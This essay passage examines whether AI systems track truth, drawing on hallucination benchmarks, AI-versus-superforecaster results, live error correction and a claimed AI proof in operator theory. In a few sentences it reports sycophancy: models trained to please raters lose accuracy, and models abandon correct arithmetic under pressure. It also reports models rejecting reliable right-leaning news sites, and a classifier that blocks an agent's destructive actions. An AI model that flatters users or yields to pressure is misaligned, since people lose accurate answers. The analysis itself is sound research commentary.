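*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong guesses. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 questions, which models answer without tools. The evaluators report accuracy separately from the hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. The model abstained on most of the other questions in that group.

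In April 2026 Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%, and a version of Grok 4.20 as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that by November Google's then unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4.2%, the lowest among models that got at least 45% of the questions right. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right, but Voss mistakes it for a share of all factual questions. If Gemini 4 Carbon got exactly 45% right, it answered 1,350 of the 3,000 questions correctly, gave wrong answers to about 69 of the other 1,650, and abstained on nearly all the rest. About 95% of the answers it gave would then have been right.

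A low hallucination rate doesn't by itself show that a model knows much. A program that never answered would score 0%, and in June 2026 the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's list was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Gemini's combination of scores is more impressive. A model that abstained at random would not be right nearly every time it answered unless it also knew most of the answers it withheld, which is a reason to doubt some critics' claim that models can't monitor their own uncertainty.

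The incentives have also changed since Kalai and colleagues reviewed them. Artificial Analysis ranks models on a general index that weights accuracy at 10% and avoiding hallucination at 5%. If a model gets half the questions right, another guess raises its combined score, on average, only if the guess is more than roughly 50% likely to be correct.

People are overconfident too. In 1977 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, and found that the volunteers were wrong too often when they felt certain. Many were willing to stake money on their confidence. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value of some quantity. The true value should have fallen outside the range 2% of the time, but did so about 43% of the time. After the students had seen their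 results, their ranges for new questions still missed the true value about 23% of the time.

Weather forecasters do far better, probably because they make similar forecasts every day and soon find out whether they were right. Kalai and colleagues argue that students bluff in exams for the same reason that models do. Outside school, people who make up birthdays soon embarrass themselves. How well people recognize what they don't know therefore depends a good deal on what happens when they are wrong, and the falling hallucination rates suggest that the same is true of models.

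### Questions that no text answers yet

A model can do well on factual questions by remembering text, so a high score may show only that earlier writers were right. Forecasting questions avoid this problem because nobody knows the answer when the forecast is made. One question in a 2026 tournament was whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15. To do better than Ada, a forecaster has to respond to something in the world that is connected with the outcome, as the van is with the closures.

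EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. People's collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, though they were systematically biased in some important areas. The forecasts came from groups of people who had chosen to forecast, and most individuals would probably do worse.

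The usual human benchmark for AI forecasts is the superforecaster, researchers' name for the most accurate participants in a series of forecasting tournaments. According to the Hindustan Times, a 2015 study led by the psychologist Barbara Mellers found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that would not as well 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

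ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question:

- Dataset questions come from regularly updated figures, such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. Software generates them from templates.
- Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, including Polymarket and Metaculus. They often concern one-off events.

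In October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*, GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters had 0.081. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, gets forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them.

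If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time (p = 0.41). The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results neither establish a difference in accuracy nor rule one out, and the institute describes them as more consistent with parity than with AI outperforming people. It considers market questions the better test of judgment because models have an advantage on the other questions from looking up large amounts of data. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

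### Against people forecasting today

The humans in that comparison made their forecasts in July 2024. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the institute is comparing improving models with old forecasts from people who worked mostly alone and hardly updated their predictions, although superforecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute also says that its statistical extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time. The institute has promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. No results from that round seem to have appeared by early December.

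Metaculus tournaments don't have this problem, because professional forecasters answer the same questions as the AI systems, or bots, in the same season. In each tournament, Metaculus compares the combined forecasts of ten professionals with those of the ten best bots, which it chooses by their results on other questions. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

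| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led the bots by 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, so a gap of that size in either direction would be unsurprising if the teams were equally good. Neither of the 2026 results supports Good Judgment's earlier claim that Metaculus's professionals led the bots "by a large margin" in every quarterly competition.

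When Wilson ranked people and bots individually, human professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. Combining bots helps only if they are good, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. In the spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 questions, but Metaculus found that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, a difference that an average can hide.

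On September 5, 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time in the seasonal forecasting contest, which is open to the public. Other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, a developer in Texas, built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for about $2,000. As the Hindustan Times notes, the people who enter the Cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions cover only about four months. So although the AI's victory was clearer here than in the contest against professionals, it is weaker evidence that AIs match the best human forecasters.

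### Forecasting or copying?

Good Judgment's other main objection is that the systems may be copying. ForecastBench includes a market price with each market question, and the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together exactly.)

A pseudonymous analyst, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what a forecaster would score by submitting that price unchanged. ForecastBench converts errors into an index:

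index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Always saying 50% therefore gives an index of 50. The benchmark also adjusts market scores for how hard the questions were, using the market's own error. Dominus obtained these figures for August 11, 2026:

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
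| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than a copier would have. Dominus also tested 527 sets of forecasts individually and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The adjustment uses the market price on the day that forecasts were due, although Dominus describes the result as losing to the price the forecasters had seen. The due-date price was ten days newer and more accurate, so matching it was harder than matching the price they had seen.

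Cassi's system and the superforecasters were the only two that clearly beat the market before the correction, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had already singled them out. This argument is less convincing for Cassi's system, because the institute had singled it out for doing well on the same leaderboard.

The superforecasters also had the market prices, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." A forecast close to the price doesn't prove that the forecaster copied it. About half of the market questions have a price within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, and any competent forecaster will give a similar figure for an event that is almost settled. The baseline models' results are more informative because their prompts differed only in whether they included the price, and without it the models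 did hardly better than a coin toss.

Copying a price would be a form of inherited tracking. Traders bet on what they learn from the news and from other people, and the price would have been different if they had learnt something different. A forecast that repeats the price therefore depends on the same facts, but only through the traders' work and only up to the moment when somebody recorded the price. On the questions for which Dominus had both prices, the ten-day-old price had a Brier score of 0.0843, compared with 0.0767 for the newer one. A copier also repeats any mistake in the price, just as the reader of the old newspaper repeats the reporter's mistakes.

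To go beyond inherited tracking, a forecaster has to notice something the market has missed. The Financial Times tested this on US Federal Reserve interest rate decisions. According to Good Judgment's summary, an AI system only matched the market, and it cited market-based trackers as a main source in its explanations. Superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 decision, for example, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s.

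Some evidence suggests that AI forecasters do more than copy. FutureSearch, the company whose AI came fifth in the Metaculus Cup, bets real money where the AI's forecast disagrees with the market. Its $100,000 portfolio grew by 6% between June and September 2026. The gain can't have come from copying the market, because nobody can make money by agreeing with it, but a few months of profit could easily be luck. Metaculus also hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots, so the bots can't copy them, though a bot with web access could still look up prices on another platform.

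In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville offers another explanation for the bots' success. He thinks they make up for weaker judgment by doing far more research. People rely on judgment partly because they don't have time to look everything up, but a bot can base almost every part of a forecast on how often similar things have happened. For one question, a bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. De Neufville works with Preseen, the company that built that bot, so he has seen such systems closely but isn't a neutral judge.

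Matching professional forecasters is therefore good evidence of tracking truth. A system that relied only on old text or on what sounded plausible could not keep up with them on events that nobody had yet written about. But the same score could come from reading prices, collecting past frequencies, working out what causes what, or some mixture of these, and it is hard to tell which from ordinary forecasting questions.

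### What if things were different?

Conditional questions may separate them better. A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win an election. Prediction markets offer few of these, partly because they have to refund every bet if the condition isn't met, so there is seldom a price to copy. In November 2026 the blog Astral Codex Ten reported that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a conditional was. Experts at the institute thought current systems were still behind the best superforecasters, but wouldn't say whether they were behind the average person. The institute is preparing a new test.

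Causal questions are even harder. Suppose a bad economy makes voters turn to the Democrats and lasts into the following year. The answer to "If the Democrats win, will the economy probably be bad next year?" is then yes, even if their victory does the economy no harm. To find out whether it does harm, a forecaster has to compare what would happen if the Democrats won with what would happen if the Republicans won and everything else were the same.

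A forecaster can do very well on ordinary questions without being able to make this comparison. Ben forecasts the footbridge closures from the works van, and he would stay accurate as long as the van kept appearing before closures. But if somebody borrowed the van for a week, Ben would need to know that the workers, not the van, close the bridge. The taxi-route networks similarly gave excellent directions until a detour took them off the usual streets. Governments most need forecasts when they try a policy that nobody has tried before, and AI forecasters may fail in the same way then if they have learnt mainly which events tend to go together.

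Researchers can rarely check a causal forecast about a real event, such as an election, because it happens only once. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to see directly what difference it makes. A system that forecasts well in Freeciv might still fail in real politics, but researchers can use the game to test whether the system confuses correlation with causation.

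Long-range forecasts are also mostly untested, because competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgment still has an advantage when forecasting years ahead.

People and AI systems can also make the same mistake. Both have underestimated progress in AI year after year, according to Astral Codex Ten. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical questions, by the end of the year, and AI has since solved one. A single miss at 5% proves little, because one such forecast in 20 should be wrong. A run of misses in the same direction is more worrying, but a contest between people and machines can't reveal it, because everyone who said 5% gets the same poor Brier score for that question, (0.05 − 1)², or about 0.90.

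## Check whether a fresh error can be noticed and repaired

A forecaster who gives an event a 5% chance and then sees it happen can change her next forecast. Her Brier score includes the miss, but it doesn't measure whether she could find out about it. Two systems could score equally on questions about the footbridge up to last night, even if only one can find out that workers closed it this morning. That system has live correction, the ability to detect and repair an error about a current fact through a channel that is open when it answers.

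### Old corrections and new ones

Reynolds calls a statement answerable to a fact if a mismatch between the two can affect whether a system produces, keeps or withdraws the statement. His example is "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A laboratory might report this after testing the sample with an instrument regularly checked against known standards. A language model might produce the same sentence because such figures are common in laboratory reports. The sentence means the same in both cases, but only the laboratory's figure would have been different if the sample had contained more lead.

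A mismatch can affect a model's answer in two ways. Suppose an editor rang the council last year, learnt that a reporter had named the wrong bridge, and corrected the story before it went to print. A model trained on the corrected story benefits from that phone call. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability, and inherited tracking is valuable because of it. Live answerability requires a way for a new mismatch to affect the answer now.

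A model doesn't necessarily inherit useful corrections from the text it is trained on. For example, newspapers that deny a dictator's death may have carefully edited their stories to fit the party line. Similarly, raters who prefer answers that agree with them can teach a model to track their approval closely while its statements become less accurate.

Reynolds also expects models to retain general patterns from training better than specific details. A model may therefore explain a well-documented subject correctly but invent a quotation, a catalogue number or a list of authors. Readers would need those details to check the explanation, and search should help with them more than with most things.

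### What a correction needs

A system can have access to the facts and still fail to correct its errors. Reynolds lists five features that a system must have, at least to some degree, along one connected path. Suppose workers closed the bridge at eight this morning, but the model with the council's feed has drafted the answer "open" from last year's newspaper.

1. **Access to the target.** The closure has to affect something that reaches the system. It does if the clerk records it, but not if she is off sick.
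2. **Detectability.** The system has to register that the entry conflicts with its draft. It won't if the feed lists the bridge under a reference number that nothing links to its name.
3. **An independent check.** The check must not simply repeat the error. A second model trained on the same newspaper would probably approve the draft.
4. **Attribution.** The conflict has to be specific enough to guide a response. "Footbridge closed since 08:00" is specific enough, but "data error" is not.
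5. **Effective uptake.** The answer has to improve in time to be of use. A correction that arrives after the user has walked to the river is too late for her.

Reynolds imagines a thermometer with a separate monitor that correctly warns when its readings drift. If the staff ignore every warning, the first four features are present but the error remains.

The walker at the barrier has all five. She can see the barrier, notice that it conflicts with what she expected, test it by pushing, work out that the way is blocked and turn back. The reader at home and the model without a feed both lack the first. A neighbour could supply it by phone, and a user could supply it by typing the news into the chat, but neither the reader nor the model could then check whether the informant was right.

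Uptake is effective only if the new answer is better than the old one. When Sokol and colleagues argued against correct arithmetic, the models readily switched to wrong answers. So we can't measure live correction by counting how often a system changes its answers, since an excellent system may seldom need to and a poor one may do so all the time. Reynolds recommends measuring how often a system corrects its errors and how often it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

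It is easy to underestimate the value of an independent check. In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions about whether bridges are open or closed and gets 100 wrong. Two other systems answer the same questions. Each also gets 100 wrong, and each objects whenever its answer differs from the model's.

| Checker | Model's mistakes it repeats | Mistakes it catches | Right answers it objects to |
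|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same text as the model | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Makes unrelated mistakes | 10 | 90 | 90 |

The second checker is no more accurate than the first, but it catches more than four times as many mistakes. Half of its objections are wrong, so a system that always adopted its answers would still get 100 questions wrong. The benefit comes from sending somebody to look whenever the system and the checker disagree. With the second checker, this would take 180 visits and find 90 mistakes, compared with 40 visits and 20 mistakes with the first.

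Asking one model the same question several times and taking the most common answer has a similar limitation. It can remove random errors, but every attempt still relies on the same outdated information.

### Predictions without results

The distinction between inherited and live correction follows from how models work, so it doesn't need an experiment. Reynolds also makes the empirical claim that we can predict where a system will succeed, and which addition would help it most, by identifying its routes and features in advance. He has designed tests for it but has not reported results from real systems.

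One test uses two sets of medical questions. Guidelines or other records contain the answers to the first set, while the second set requires a current measurement or observation of a patient. If his account is right, search should mainly help with the first set and a measuring tool with the second. If search alone helped equally with both, that would count against his account.

Another test compares a checker from the model's own family with one that developers trained separately. Both have the same information, accuracy and rules for revising answers. Reynolds predicts that the checker whose mistakes overlap less with the model's will produce more useful corrections. A further test compares a frozen copy of a record with a live connection to it, both when the record changes and when it doesn't.

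A simpler theory, that systems do better when they have more relevant information, predicts the same result as Reynolds for the medical questions. A version that allows for changing information also predicts the same result for the frozen record. The test of checkers is more informative because both checkers have the same information, although a theory that also counted overlapping errors could predict that result too. Reynolds accepts this and says his account will be justified only if, with every prediction fixed beforehand, it predicts results for new combinations of tools and tasks better than its rivals do. For now, his five features are a useful checklist for finding what a system lacks, but we don't know whether they predict its performance better than simpler measures would.

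### Does a learner have to act?

The walker can push the barrier as well as look at it. Some researchers think acting on the world is essential to understanding it, and the classic experiment supporting this view used kittens.

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark, except for sessions in a lit carousel. One kitten in each pair walked around in a harness linked to a small gondola, which carried the other kitten through the same turns. Both therefore saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw by moving.

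Held and Hein then tested whether the kittens put out their paws when approaching a surface, avoided an apparent drop beneath a sheet of glass, and blinked at an approaching object. The active kittens behaved normally and the passive ones failed. The passive kittens' basic eye responses were normal, and they could place their paws correctly when they felt a surface, so damaged eyes or weak limbs probably did not explain the failures. They also recovered quickly once they could move freely in the light. Hein later found that kittens with no visual experience could not learn to reach for things by sight until they had learnt to walk by sight.

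Critics have offered other explanations of the carousel result. The passive kitten may have learnt the wrong lesson, because any steps it tried to take had no regular effect on what it saw. It may also have stopped paying attention. In the 1980s Richard Walk and his colleagues found that kittens could learn to judge depth without walking around if they had something interesting to watch. The tests measured what the kittens did, so the passive ones may have seen the drop without knowing how to respond to it.

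The experiment is good evidence that moving around helps animals learn to guide their movements by sight. It is much weaker evidence about whether a system can learn facts without acting, and it doesn't show that a passive learner can never catch up.

In *Generating meaning* (2024), Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, including Friston and Clark, make a broader case based on active inference, a theory that extends predictive processing to action. According to this theory, a creature can deal with a prediction error by changing its prediction or by acting to change what it senses. It can also act to get information, as the walker does when she goes closer to the barrier. To stay alive, it has to predict and control the effects of its movements, so it constantly tests its model of the world. Pezzulo and colleagues argue that such testing is essential for genuine understanding, and that generative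 AI systems trained passively lack it.

Clark (2024), in *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind*, explains that action helps separate causes from things that merely occur together. He often sees his cat and his furniture at the same time, but neither causes the other. If he treads on the cat's tail and it wails, he learns what caused the wailing.

The works van makes the difference measurable. Workers close the bridge on 60% of mornings when the van is there, and on 30% of mornings overall. Suppose Ben borrows an identical van and parks it by the bridge on mornings chosen at random. If vans have no effect on closures, he should find that

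P(closure | van is there) = 0.6, but P(closure | do(van is there)) = 0.3

Here "do" means that somebody put the van there regardless of what usually brings it. Ben could watch the bridge for years without finding the second figure, but he could get a fair estimate by parking the van there for a few weeks.

Clark says that text gives a model a "verbal fossil trail" of what people have done and what happened next. He compares the model to someone with a huge library of past experiments who can't conduct any new ones. But one can learn a great deal about causes from such a library. If Ben published his parking results, somebody who had never touched a van could learn from them that vans don't close bridges. The New York taxi networks also suggest that variety in the data can partly replace exploration. The network trained on random wanderings never chose a turn during training, yet it coped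 with detours far better than the one trained on the shortest routes.

Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, accept that agency may be unnecessary if the data are large and varied enough to include everything that matters, but they suspect that a system limited to human data can't go beyond what people know and express. Action has a clearer advantage when a question is new. No existing record contains the result of pushing this barrier this morning, so someone or something has to push it to find out.

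### What developers have added

Clark wrote in January 2024 that text-predicting systems had no practical ability to intervene in the world. Developers have since connected many models to tools that let them do so. The table shows which of the five features each addition can supply.

| Addition | What it supplies | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Access to records | The record is out of date or comes from the source of the original error |
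| Code execution | All five, for what a program does | The tests don't cover what the user needs |
| Image input | Access to what a camera sees now | The model describes something that isn't in the picture |
| Memory across sessions | Uptake that lasts longer | The system also saves false corrections |
| Training against a checker | All five during training | The checker is no longer there when the model answers |
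| A robot body | Access through movement and its results | Trials are slow, and some failures are hard to explain |

Code execution gives the clearest example of live correction. A model writes a function and the surrounding software runs it. If a test fails, the error message often identifies the faulty line, and the model can change it and run the test again. The check is largely independent because the result doesn't depend on what the model expected. But if the model also wrote the test, a faulty program may pass because the model misunderstood the task the same way both times.

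A camera pointed at the footbridge gives a model access to the barrier but doesn't by itself provide a check on the model's description. Reynolds expects image input to help models recognise objects more than measure them or predict what will happen if somebody moves them. A model could correctly report a barrier across the bridge and still be wrong about whether the barrier would hold if somebody leant on it.

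Saved notes can carry a correction into later conversations, but they can also preserve a hoax, so memory is most useful with a way to check what goes into it.

Developers can also use a second program to check a model's actions before they take effect. Reynolds describes a coding agent from Anthropic in which a classifier blocks actions it flags as destructive or irreversible. The system can then detect an error and respond to it even when the model misses it. However, the classifier assesses safety rather than truth, and nobody has published measurements of whether its mistakes are independent of the model's.

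### Why a checker's lessons stop

Training against a checker can supply all five features while it lasts. Suppose a model is learning multiplication. It answers that 17 × 24 is 418, a calculator returns 408, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the wrong answer less likely. The error changes the model's future behavior, and the calculator doesn't make the same mistake.

Once training ends, the weights stay fixed and the calculator is no longer connected. If the model then gives a wrong product, nothing detects the error unless somebody reconnects a calculator. The training is still useful because arithmetic doesn't change, so a correction made during training, such as 17 × 24 = 408, stays correct.

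The same method works badly for the footbridge. Developers could ask a model every day for a year whether the bridge was open and reward it for agreeing with the council's feed. The model might learn that closures are more common in winter or after floods, but from the first day after training it would have only those patterns to rely on. It could instead learn to consult the feed before answering, but that would correct errors only while the feed was connected.

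### Robots and imagined worlds

A robot that drops a glass gets an immediate signal that something went wrong. For this reason, many researchers want AI systems to learn by moving around, or at least from video of things moving. In robotics, a world model predicts how a robot's actions will change its surroundings. The robot can use it to rehearse several movements and choose the best.

Rehearsing an action in a world model doesn't independently check the model's predictions. If the model wrongly predicts that a glass will stay on a sloping shelf, it will repeat the error in every rehearsal. The error shows when the robot lets go of a real glass. In 2025 researchers at Meta trained a network called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. A robot arm using the network predicted the results of possible movements, made one, and took a new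 camera image before planning the next. The new image could correct the robot's estimate of where an object was, although the network's weights didn't change.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks success with text and mathematics reveals little about such abilities. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes his post from November 22, 2026. He pointed out that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while companies with billions of hours of driving data still have no car that can drive itself everywhere. People replied that the teenager had already spent 17 years learning about the world, and that driverless cars were already carrying passengers.

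Both replies are fair. LeCun's comparison is evidence that people learn to drive from much less driving than machines do, but it doesn't show that machines can't correct errors as they happen. A driverless car that brakes because a child has stepped into the road is responding to a fact that no training text contained.

Learning by trial and error in the physical world is still hard. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston note that friction, wear and delays make movement harder to learn outside a simulator, and that methods that succeed in games depend on clear scores. Dropping a glass is an obvious error, but a robot that helps care for somebody may never find out which of its actions made her feel worse.

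### A theorem that no text contained

Mathematics is a difficult case for the view that a system needs senses to go beyond what people have told it. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published its model Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem.

The problem concerns operators, which are rules that move the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a point out of it. For example, if you rotate a room about a vertical axis, every point on the axis stays on the axis. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every operator T has at least one line that it keeps in place, because there is always a non-zero vector v and a number λ such that

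Tv = λv

Mathematicians wanted to know whether something similar holds in infinitely many dimensions. The space ℓ² consists of infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. An operator on this space is bounded if there is a limit to the factor by which it can stretch vectors. The question was whether every bounded operator on ℓ² has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space.

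Mathematicians have known since 1954 that the answer is yes for one important class of operators, and in 1973 Victor Lomonosov extended this to a larger class. In 2013 Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that the answer is always yes. Within days, other mathematicians found a gap in the proof. Cowen and Gallardo could not close it, and they withdrew the paper. In 2023 Per Enflo also argued that the answer is yes, but mathematicians have not accepted his argument.

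Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an internal research model found the argument on November 14, and the paper is five pages long. The proof constructs the operator as the limit of simpler ones on increasingly large finite spaces, then shows that assuming an invariant subspace leads to a contradiction. Nine days earlier, while working on the problem, Claude had read a construction from an OpenAI result on a related but easier question. Claude used earlier text, but no earlier text contained the answer.

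Anthropic also published a version in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Two external checkers accepted the main theorems. Their method is independent of the model's. The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that language models are statistical, while Lean applies logical rules literally. Programmers have also written Lean's core in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

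A checker like this can make an unreliable source of ideas very useful. As the Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out, a model may produce thousands of flawed arguments, but only arguments that pass the check survive. The checker detects a flaw and reports where it is, so the model can try again. The model doesn't need a camera or a body for this, and Reynolds accepts that proofs allow correction without access to the physical world.

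Lean can't detect that it has been given the wrong statement to check, so people still have to make sure the statement is right. Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports that no machine confirmed that the Lean theorem matches the one in the paper, and that Anthropic listed the differences between the two versions. For instance, the Lean version uses a weaker kind of limit to obtain the operator, and one estimate has an extra factor of two.

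### Why the footbridge is different

The definitions and axioms settle whether a given operator has an invariant subspace, so a proof that follows from them is correct wherever and whenever somebody checks it. But neither the axioms nor any text written before this morning settles whether a footbridge is open now.

Suppose everything that reaches a system, including its weights, its prompt and the results of its tools, would be exactly the same whether or not workers closed the bridge today. Then

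P(answer "closed" | closed today) = P(answer "closed" | not closed today)

The likelihood ratio for today's closure is 1, and better reasoning by the system cannot change it. A better reasoner might use weather records or past repairs to estimate the chance of a closure more accurately, but would give the same estimate whether or not the closure happened. A brilliant mathematician in a windowless room has the same limitation.

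Infobae's *Un matemático de Anthropic usó Claude para demostrar la hipótesis de Riemann* (2026) reports LeCun's stronger claim that progress in areas with automatic evaluation doesn't carry over to tasks that need real-world experiments. This claim is about ability and may turn out to be wrong, since a model that becomes better at finding flaws in proofs may also become better at designing experiments. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* leaves open how far such abilities generalise. Even if they generalise completely, someone will still have to run the experiment and report the result to the model.

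### When people can't check either

People can notice and correct errors as they go in much of what they do each day. If a woman misjudges a step, she stumbles, and if she misremembers where she left her keys, she finds an empty hook. Throughout her life, she has corrected such errors by checking perception, action, memory and other people's remarks against one another.

They do much less for beliefs about the distant past. Someone who has the wrong date for a medieval battle can believe it for 60 years without consequences. Historians may discover a better document, but she won't know unless she happens to read about it. Even historians have only the evidence that survived, and they can't go back to observe the battle. Reynolds says that frontier science can have a similar problem when the consequences of an error come late or lie beyond what current instruments can detect.

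Having a body doesn't always help a person notice an error, even when the error is about that body. For decades doctors blamed stomach ulcers mainly on stress and acid. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium causes many of them. A patient who had learnt the older explanation could feel her ulcer every day, but the pain would have been the same on either theory. Researchers needed microscopes and laboratory cultures to find the cause.

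People often depend on others to correct fresh errors, as they do for much of what they know. The mathematicians who found the gap in the 2013 proof corrected a claim that almost nobody else could have checked. People who had heard only the announcement kept believing the claim until they learned it had been withdrawn.

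## Decide whether the remaining difference is one of degree or of kind

Someone who heard the 2013 proof announced but missed its withdrawal would have been wrong in the same way as a language model trained only on the announcement. The walker at the footbridge and a model without a feed have much less in common. Examples can support either view, so we need to know what would count as a difference of kind rather than degree.

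### Three criteria

A difference that no increase in amount or accuracy would remove could arise in any of three ways:

- One side wholly lacks a property that the other has. A stone, for example, isn't bad at smelling things, because it has no sense of smell at all.
- Success and failure on the two sides need different explanations. A parrot and a child may both say "four" when someone asks what two and two make, but only the child is adding, so only the child can cope with three and two.
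- No series of small changes leads from one to the other. Whole numbers are odd or even, and none is slightly odd.

These criteria can conflict. A text-only model has no sight, so by the first criterion it differs in kind from a sighted person. But so does a blind person, and few people would conclude that the blind have a different kind of mind. Developers can also add sight to a model gradually, perhaps starting with a camera that sends one blurred picture a day. The answer therefore depends on what we allow to increase. No amount of extra text from last year would show a model the bridge as it is today, but a new channel would.

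Even an old report and a live view have small steps between them. In the invented figures used earlier, the bridge's status differs from a year-old report with probability 0.3. If the status is equally likely to change at any time of year, the chance that an accurate report is still right after t years is

(1 + 0.4ᵗ) ÷ 2

| Age of the report | Chance that it is still right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
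| One year | 0.70 | 2.3 |
| One month | 0.963 | 26 |
| One week | 0.9913 | 114 |
| One day | 0.9987 | 797 |

A report less than about six weeks old is better evidence than the word of the walker, whose ratio is 19. If developers retrained a model on accurate reports every year, then every month, then every night, its answers would gradually become better evidence than hers. But if workers closed the bridge this morning, the closure can't have affected last night's training. The difference is therefore one of degree across many days, but one of kind for a fact newer than any information the system has received.

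The philosopher L. A. Paul pointed out in January 2026 that two things can belong to one kind at one level of description and to two kinds at another. A wind-up watch and a digital watch are the same kind of thing to someone checking the time, but not to someone repairing them. For truth-tracking, the relevant level of description is the one that covers whether answers depend on facts. Differences in mechanism matter at that level if they change what the answers depend on or the conditions in which that dependence fails.

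### Text as a walk on a graph

Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the most detailed case for a difference in kind. They describe text generation as a walk on a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a token, the arrows leading from it carry the model's probabilities for the next token, and a finished answer is the path the software took.

They argue that nothing in this procedure separates a true path from a false one. An apparent conclusion is only where the path stops. Settings that make token choice more or less random change the probabilities but add nothing related to truth.

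But the graph leaves out how the model computes its probabilities. The weights on the arrows change at every step, because the next token depends on the whole text so far. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, too many to store a set of weights for each. The network has to compute the weights, and it might do so with or without a model of the world. Othello-GPT's games are also walks from token to token, yet it used an internal representation of the board to predict moves.

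The description would also fit any speaker. We could assign a probability to each word the walker might say next, given everything she has said and seen. When she says "The bridge is closed", she too follows a path through possible words, a likely one because she can see the barrier. This wouldn't show that she has no beliefs. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could correctly reply that much more goes on in a person than the choice of words, but their argument would then rest on those other processes instead of the graph.

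They also claim that nothing inside a model distinguishes true continuations from false ones. The experiments that found internal signals for truth count against this, even if those signals are imperfect.

### How models and people judge the news

Quattrociocchi's group has also compared models with people directly. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the homepages of 2,286 English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites against written standards. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it rated unreliable. They did worse on reliable sites, and were more likely to reject one if it leaned to the right. Two of the models rejected about a third of the reliable sites.

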